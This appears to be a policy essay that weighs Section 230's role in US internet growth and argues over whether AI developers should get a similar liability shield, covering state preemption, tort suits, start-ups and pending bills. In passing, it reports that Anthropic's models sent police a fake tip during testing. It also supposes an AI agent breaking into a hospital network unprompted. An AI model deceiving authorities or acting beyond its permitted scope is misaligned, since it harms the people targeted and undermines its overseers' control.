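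The report's most dramatic numbers are also wrong. It says an American internet company was five times as likely as a European one to raise over $10 million, and nearly ten times as likely to raise over $100 million. Those are roughly the ratios between the *numbers* of such companies, but Masnick's sample had 27,538 American companies and only 12,381 European ones. An American company was in fact about 2.6 times as likely to raise over $10 million and 3.9 times as likely to raise over $100 million. That gap is still large, and it still has many possible causes.

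Masnick's comparison of music streaming companies is more interesting. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, and America's copyright rules for online hosts resemble Europe's. If liability law matters, Europe should do better in businesses where copyright is the main risk. It did in music streaming, where European companies raised $900 million from 2000 to 2014 and American ones raised a little over $300 million. But this is one small industry, in which Spotify and Deezer raised the most money. Both license their music from record companies, so they don't depend on protection for hosting users' uploads.

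Masnick's before-and-after comparisons are weaker. Investment in Indian start-ups rose from $15.4 billion in the three years before a 2015 court ruling strengthened legal protection to $46.9 billion in the three years after. But those totals cover all start-ups, and mobile data became much cheaper in India over the same period. In Argentina, investment did not clearly rise after a similar ruling in 2014. Masnick reasonably concludes that legal protection may do little where there isn't already a start-up industry.

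The most careful study is about copyright. In *Lost in the Clouds*, Lerner and Rafert (2015) examined a dispute over Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record television programs on its servers instead of on a box at home. In August 2008 an appeals court held that this did not infringe copyright, which reassured people investing in cloud computing. Lerner and Rafert measured cloud companies' share of all venture investment in information technology in the United States and the European Union from 2006 to 2010. They subtracted Europe's change from America's to cancel out trends common to both. They estimated that the ruling, together with French and German decisions that went the other way, brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade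 group, paid for the study along with Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse.

Europe is a weak comparison because its cloud companies received so little venture investment that a single deal could have changed the trend. They received about $7 million a quarter before the ruling and $9 million after it, compared with $131 million and $185 million in the United States. CCIA's *Study Links EU Risks To Lower Venture Capital Investment* (2012), which announced the follow-up on France and Germany, said that a French ruling had reduced investment by $4.6 million a quarter. But in Lerner and Rafert's own data, venture investment in French cloud companies rose from zero in the three years before that ruling to a small amount afterward, so the reported reduction is a shortfall relative to other European countries.

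Masnick cites this research as finding $2 billion to $5 billion in extra investment. The actual investment was smaller. *Lost in the Clouds*, an earlier version of the study by Borek, Christensen and colleagues, gives that range as the equivalent in ordinary corporate research spending, on the theory that venture capital produces more innovation per dollar.

Still, the Cablevision study is good evidence that investors respond when a court removes a specific legal threat. Shares in 25 listed cloud companies also beat the market by more than 1% over the two days around the ruling. If one copyright decision could do that, Section 230 probably affected investment too, but that doesn't show it created most of a multitrillion-dollar industry.

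Industry groups have published larger estimates, but these forecast what would happen if the protection disappeared. The Internet Association's *Economic Value of Internet Intermediaries and the Role of Liability Protections* presents a 2017 analysis that the consultancy NERA did for the association, which represented large internet companies. NERA estimated that weakening both Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor would cost the country $44 billion and 425,000 jobs a year. It surveyed consumers about search engines with more advertisements and cloud services with higher prices, and calculated that revenue from these services would fall by 10%. According to the Internet Association's *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts US Economy*, NERA applied this reduction to the entire internet sector, although search and cloud services made up only 18% of it.

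Even if the $44 billion estimate is right, it was only about 0.2% of GDP, and it covers two laws combined. That is hard to reconcile with R Street's claim about economic growth. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that NERA asked about existing services, and that a survey can't measure the value of companies that would never have started without the laws.

CCIA's *Repealing Section 230 Would Cost Americans Over $2.2 Trillion* rests on less evidence. CCIA assumes that one in a million posts would lead to a lawsuit costing $100,000. With 1.1 trillion posts a year, that makes $110 billion in annual legal costs, which CCIA converts into a $2.2 trillion fall in share prices. If one post in 100 million led to a lawsuit, the same arithmetic would give a fall of $22 billion.

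### Europe had a shield too

The European Union adopted its own protection in the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000. A company is not liable for material it hosts for users if it doesn't know the material is illegal and removes it promptly on finding out. Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor users. Member states had to comply by 2002, before Facebook, YouTube or Twitter existed. A European trade body commissioned Copenhagen Economics' *Online Intermediaries* (2012) to measure the economic contribution of firms that rely on this protection. Masnick cites a later study by the same consultancy that put the contribution at €430 billion in 2012. R Street's method would also count Europe's law as a success.

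Chander replies that the European version is much weaker. The directive sets out no procedure for complaints, so a host can't be sure when it "knows" enough to be liable, and courts can issue injunctions more freely. He contrasts two cases against eBay over listings for counterfeit or unauthorized goods. Europe's top court held that eBay could lose its protection if it played an active role in the sales, while an American appeals court mostly ruled for eBay against the jeweler Tiffany. But these were trademark cases, which Section 230 doesn't cover, so the American judges protected eBay without relying on it.

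American platforms also won in Europe, where European law applied to them, and a European start-up with American users could invoke Section 230 in an American court. The law's main advantage for American firms must therefore have been a safer home market while they were small. That's plausible, since a lawsuit that Facebook could afford in 2012 might have shut it down in 2004. Neither Chander nor Masnick measures this advantage.

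American copyright law raises another difficulty. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host generally keeps its protection from liability only if it removes infringing material when the owner complains. This is close to the European rule, and damages can reach $150,000 for each work. YouTube still grew up under this law, and the safe harbor protected it when the media company Viacom sued over the many infringing videos on the site.

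Masnick answers that copyright-dependent businesses did worse. He cites the investor David Pakman's finding that only about 4% of venture-backed digital music companies had made good returns, compared with 22.6% in e-commerce. But music companies also have to pay record labels, whatever the rule on hosting. A better reply is that libel complaints are harder for a site to judge. It can often check who owns a film, but it can't easily find out whether a plumber overcharged a customer, so the over-deletion that worried the *Zeran* court is more likely with reviews.

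### A market that already existed

Section 230 became law in February 1996. Amazon, eBay and Yahoo had all started by the end of 1995. In the statute, Congress said it wanted to preserve the "vibrant and competitive free market that presently exists" online.

Defenders can answer that the companies were tiny then and that the legal danger was new, since the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling against Prodigy came in May 1995. Both eBay and Amazon later used Section 230 in court. But some accounts exaggerate the danger. Masnick reproduces congressional testimony by Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, that Prodigy was "held liable for $200 million." As Chander notes, that was the amount the brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, had demanded, and it dropped the suit in return for an apology. The precedent might not have lasted. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy in another libel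 case under ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. Other states might have taken longer to reach that result, and the uncertainty would have hurt start-ups.

### Other reasons Europe fell behind

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, offers a rival explanation in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). A European start-up faces a market divided among many countries, languages and legal systems. It has less venture capital available and weaker stock markets for raising money. Europe's harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks. The United States has also been better at attracting talented immigrants. Yahoo, eBay and Google all had founders born abroad.

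Section 230 may have helped attract some of that capital and talent, as R Street would say, but the gap is older than the law. Masnick acknowledges that Europe's venture capital industry started decades after America's and has always been smaller.

Japan and South Korea fit Bradford's explanation less well. Each is a rich country with one main language and a unified market, yet neither produced a company like Google. Chander blames their strict laws. But South Korea's Naver, one of the portals that lost the 2009 defamation case, dominated search at home for years under those laws. Alibaba and Tencent became giants in China, where platforms must police what users post, though the government also kept many American competitors out. Strict liability therefore doesn't prevent large internet companies from emerging in a protected or distinctive home market.

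Support for some limit on liability extends beyond the companies that benefit from it. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has called such limits "instrumental in enabling the growth of the Internet." This description applies to Europe's conditional protection as well as to Section 230. Oxera's *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015), a study that Google commissioned, found that start-ups do better where the rules are both strong and clear, according to Masnick, though conditional rules can also be clear.

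Section 230's stronger protection probably mattered most to businesses that depended on users' opinions. Amazon could have sold books without customer reviews, but Yelp would have had nothing to offer. Without the law, any restaurant with a bad rating could have threatened to sue Yelp. Section 230 probably made the United States a safer place to start review sites, forums and social networks, and so contributed to its lead in those businesses.

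## Would a similar shield help AI, and who would bear the cost?

Under Section 230, a restaurant that can't sue Yelp over a bad review can still sue the reviewer. A shield for AI would sometimes leave the victim with nobody to sue, though in other cases he could sue someone else. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, nobody else wrote the answer, so a law that protects the company may leave the patient to pay his own hospital bill.

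### Who pays for the harm?

Suppose a developer could prevent $10 million in injuries by spending $2 million on testing. If it expects to pay for the injuries, it should do the testing. If a shield means it won't have to pay, it gains little from testing beyond protecting its reputation. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout extends this argument to investors, who she says won't fund products that carry high liability, so companies don't build them. She also credits lawsuits with making cars safer and with forcing drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

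Thierer argues, as he did in his 2016 essay, that the person who misuses the tool should pay. Few people would want Microsoft to pay when a kidnapper types a ransom note in Word. But a swindler who uses a chatbot to defraud a retiree may be anonymous, overseas or broke, leaving the retiree to bear the loss. The developer might also be able to stop thousands of swindlers with one filter. However, a developer that had to pay for every misuse would probably refuse many harmless requests, much as the *Zeran* court expected websites facing liability to delete harmless posts. Negligence law tries to avoid both results by making the developer pay only if it was careless.

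For harm that involves no misuse, Thierer relies on existing law. In his May 2025 testimony, he pointed to civil rights law, product recalls, laws against deceptive business practices and ordinary injury suits. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's view that the state's consumer protection laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. He also counted "liability threats" among the burdens on an entrepreneur in a dorm room, though he was describing new state bills. A broad shield would block the injury suits, which he had offered Congress as a reason not to regulate.

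The Trump administration now depends on those lawsuits too, and they can't replace safety rules if Congress bars them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate," according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, prefer existing liability law to new rules. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing, a White House task force told developers to report such incidents and "remedy any and all harm." But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current law is strong enough for this, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be.

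### Is preemption a form of immunity?

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that blocking state AI laws amounts to a liability shield. He called it "version 2.0 of Section 230" in a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), given to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, he said the preemption proposals so far "really are" immunity. He also said that preemption without a federal framework removes a state's authority to apply its tort law and consumer protection statutes to AI.

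The main proposals don't go that far. The 2025 House moratorium and the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which came out after Carson testified, would both still allow ordinary negligence and product liability suits. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a third proposal on the day Carson testified. It preserves any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Only the White House framework is unclear on this point.

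Carson has a better case where existing law has gaps. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." The main federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent. If an agent broke into a hospital's network without being told to, the hospital might have to rely on a negligence claim that courts have barely tested. Its state could pass a law making the developer pay, but a moratorium would stop the state from enforcing it, so preemption could leave the hospital in much the same position as if the developer had immunity.

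State AI laws can also help with ordinary negligence suits. If a statute required chatbots to respond in a particular way when a teenager mentions suicide, a jury could use that requirement to judge whether a company had been careless. Thierer told the House that states could still pass technology-neutral rules during a moratorium, but only if these did not "interfere with interstate algorithmic commerce." A company could argue that almost any rule that cost it money would interfere with that commerce.

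### Could Congress correct a mistake?

Carson's larger objection is that an early shield is hard to undo. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law," one that decides who will govern a new industry instead of how to govern it. When Congress passed it, only 7% of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. In Carson's account, the law then kept courts and legislatures from learning. Courts dismissed cases before they could work out what a careful platform should do. Legislatures couldn't experiment because Section 230 overrode state efforts and became a political "third rail" in Congress.

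He is mostly right about Congress, whose one major change was the sex-trafficking exception of 2018. But courts have changed how the law applies more than he suggests. After its Roommates.com ruling, the Ninth Circuit let a product liability suit proceed in *Lemmon v. Snap* over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury went further and found Meta and Google negligent in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by attacking the design of Instagram and YouTube, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos, instead of any particular post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled that a jury could decide whether such features cause harm independently of what the user watches. The jury awarded $3 million in damages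 and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case brought by state prosecutors.

Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the Los Angeles verdict. It argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl refused in June, and Meta appealed in July. An appeals court may yet agree with Meta. But courts are still developing the law, and the Ninth Circuit's August ruling that Section 230 does not provide immunity from suit is further evidence of this.

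The timing of the verdict supports Carson, though. It was the first of its kind, and it came 30 years after Congress passed the law, when the plaintiff had already grown up. If AI law took as long to fix, the fix would do little for the people harmed in the meantime.

Congress could put an expiry date on a shield, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft did with its three-year preemption. This would answer much of Carson's objection if Congress let the shield expire. It might not, since it made the 1998 moratorium on certain internet taxes, one of Thierer's own precedents, permanent in 2016. Still, with an expiry date, companies would have to win another vote to keep the shield, whereas opponents of a permanent shield would have to win a repeal.

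*K.G.M.* also reduces what AI developers would gain from a copy of Section 230, because plaintiffs could attack a chatbot's design in the same way. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* (2026) warns that courts might let plaintiffs relabel decisions about speech as "design" to get around the First Amendment, including in cases about generative AI. The worry is reasonable because training shapes both a chatbot's words and its behavior, and a court would struggle to separate them. But a shield that reliably blocked design claims would have to be broader than the one websites have now.

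### Small companies and open models

A start-up may run out of money before it wins a bad lawsuit that a large company could usually survive. Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, a student comment in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, uses 2019 estimates from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. Engine estimated the cost of a motion to dismiss at $15,000 to $80,000, an early motion for summary judgment at $30,000 to $150,000, and discovery through trial at $100,000 to more than $500,000. A start-up facing the largest of these bills might sensibly pay $50,000 to settle a claim it would have won.

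Masnick makes the same argument against Blackburn's plan to give AI developers a "duty of care," a legal obligation to prevent foreseeable harm. He predicts that the plan would leave "just a few giant companies providing AI," because nobody else could afford the lawsuits (quoted in Brown, 2025, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*).

A shield would help less than these figures suggest. Even with a perfect shield, a developer must file a motion to dismiss, which can cost $80,000. It avoids the remaining legal costs only if the judge can tell from the complaint that the shield applies. That is harder when protection depends on the developer's good behavior, although such shields are fairer. If a developer loses protection for recklessness, the plaintiff will allege recklessness, and the parties may need discovery to settle the question. The conditions that protect the public therefore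 also take away some of the savings that small companies need most.

It also matters which companies the shield covers. Many AI start-ups don't train large models but build products on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which makes them deployers. If the law protected only developers, an injured customer would sue the start-up, which might be unable to recover any of the cost from the company whose model failed. The RISE Act would put doctors and lawyers in a similar position.

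Cistulli wants to keep small firms in the market without giving every company immunity. Her plan would scale a company's duties to how risky its system is and to the company's "capacity," which includes its size, resources, market reach and role in building or deploying the AI. The federal government's small-business standards would determine size. Start-ups could test products on real users for 12 to 18 months under a regulator's supervision, with lighter rules but basic safeguards. Companies that took reasonable precautions in good faith would get some protection from liability for unintentional harm.

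Scaling paperwork to a company's size makes sense, but scaling liability is harder to defend. A ten-person company can release a model that millions of people use, and an injury is no less serious because the company that caused it is small. Cistulli would require "redress pathways" for people harmed by a test product, but she doesn't specify how much compensation they would receive.

Carson prefers mandatory liability insurance, priced based on a system's capabilities and risk. Insurance would replace a rare, ruinous bill with regular payments, compensate victims, and reward safer companies with lower premiums. But insurers have little claims history to price from, and a volunteer who gives a model away has no revenue to pay a premium. Carson would also accept safe harbors for developers who submit to third-party review. This is fairly close to Dean Ball's plan for private inspectors, though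 the two men take opposite positions on "immunity."

Open-source developers have the best claim to special treatment because they can't monitor how people use a model or take it back once they publish it. Calo's 2011 rule for robots would suit them reasonably well, since it spares the maker only when the owner's changes or choices cause the injury. Blackburn's draft moves slightly in this direction by treating a deployer that substantially modifies a system as its developer. But if the original developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, the draft makes them jointly liable, so a victim could collect the whole award from whichever could pay.

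### The race with China

Thierer told the House that the country needed a moratorium "to ensure we win the global AI race." As of December 2026, American companies lead that race without a settled liability shield. Reuters, as cited by Stan, lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models. All three built those models while courts had not settled whether Section 230 covers AI, and OpenAI did so while defending the Walters libel suit.

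This is hard to reconcile with R Street's 2023 warning that AI companies "could not operate at all" without Section 230. It is also hard to reconcile with Teachout's position, because investors have financed these companies heavily despite the legal risk. Perhaps they expected lenient courts, or profits large enough to cover the damages. In either case, the United States took the lead without a settled shield. Its lead might have been larger with one, since nobody can count the start-ups that fear of lawsuits prevented.

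The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. An advocate of a shield could argue that American companies don't release their best models this way because they can't control what people do with them and don't want to pay for any harm. That may be part of the reason, but American companies also keep their best models private because they sell access to them, and a shield wouldn't change that. China also isn't an example of success through legal freedom, since its government makes platforms police what users post.

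A shield might even help Chinese developers, who could invoke it in American courts as easily as OpenAI could unless Congress excluded them. Without a shield, an American company that deploys a Chinese model takes a risk. If the model injures someone, the victim will probably sue the American company, which may never recover anything from the Chinese developer. An American developer is easier to sue for its share of the damages, so liability could give businesses a reason to choose American models.

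Some supporters of liability argue that it would help competitiveness, because people need to trust AI before they will accept it. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, cite a 2025 Pew survey in which Americans were more worried about AI than people in 24 other countries. They want Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products, as part of wider consumer and safety laws. They concede that even this would probably not be enough to reassure the public.

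### Bills that would expand liability

Several members of Congress want to make AI companies easier to sue. Senators Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican behind the 2023 bill on Section 230, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, are sponsoring the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability law for AI. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would let people sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. It borrows from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that usually sides with business.

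Blackburn's draft goes much further and would repeal Section 230 entirely after two years. Her December 2025 summary had proposed only a new exception for platforms that purposefully facilitate crimes. The draft would also let people sue AI developers for negligence and, in some cases, under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Barnes & Thornburg note that it covers financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and that companies couldn't use their terms of service to avoid liability.

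Two proposals from October 2026 concern AI agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents. Developers would also have to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, who had worked with Obernolte on the June preemption draft, then released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. That would give the hospital with the rogue agent in its network a much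 simpler case.

The Senate's duty-of-care bill, which John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September, is narrower. It would apply only to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risks, and companies could go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model. It was still unclear whether injured people could sue under the new duty or only the government could enforce it.

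Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that they plan to require independent testing of advanced AI and may clarify when companies are responsible for harm. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

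A broad shield is unlikely to pass in the next two years. A strict liability law is not much more likely, because it would need some Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president whose advisers prefer existing law. A narrower compromise that combines preemption with a duty of care for the largest developers has support in both parties, but Democrats will have more power over its terms. Without such a compromise, most people harmed by AI will have to rely on state negligence and product liability law, and developers can still try to use Section 230 as a defense.
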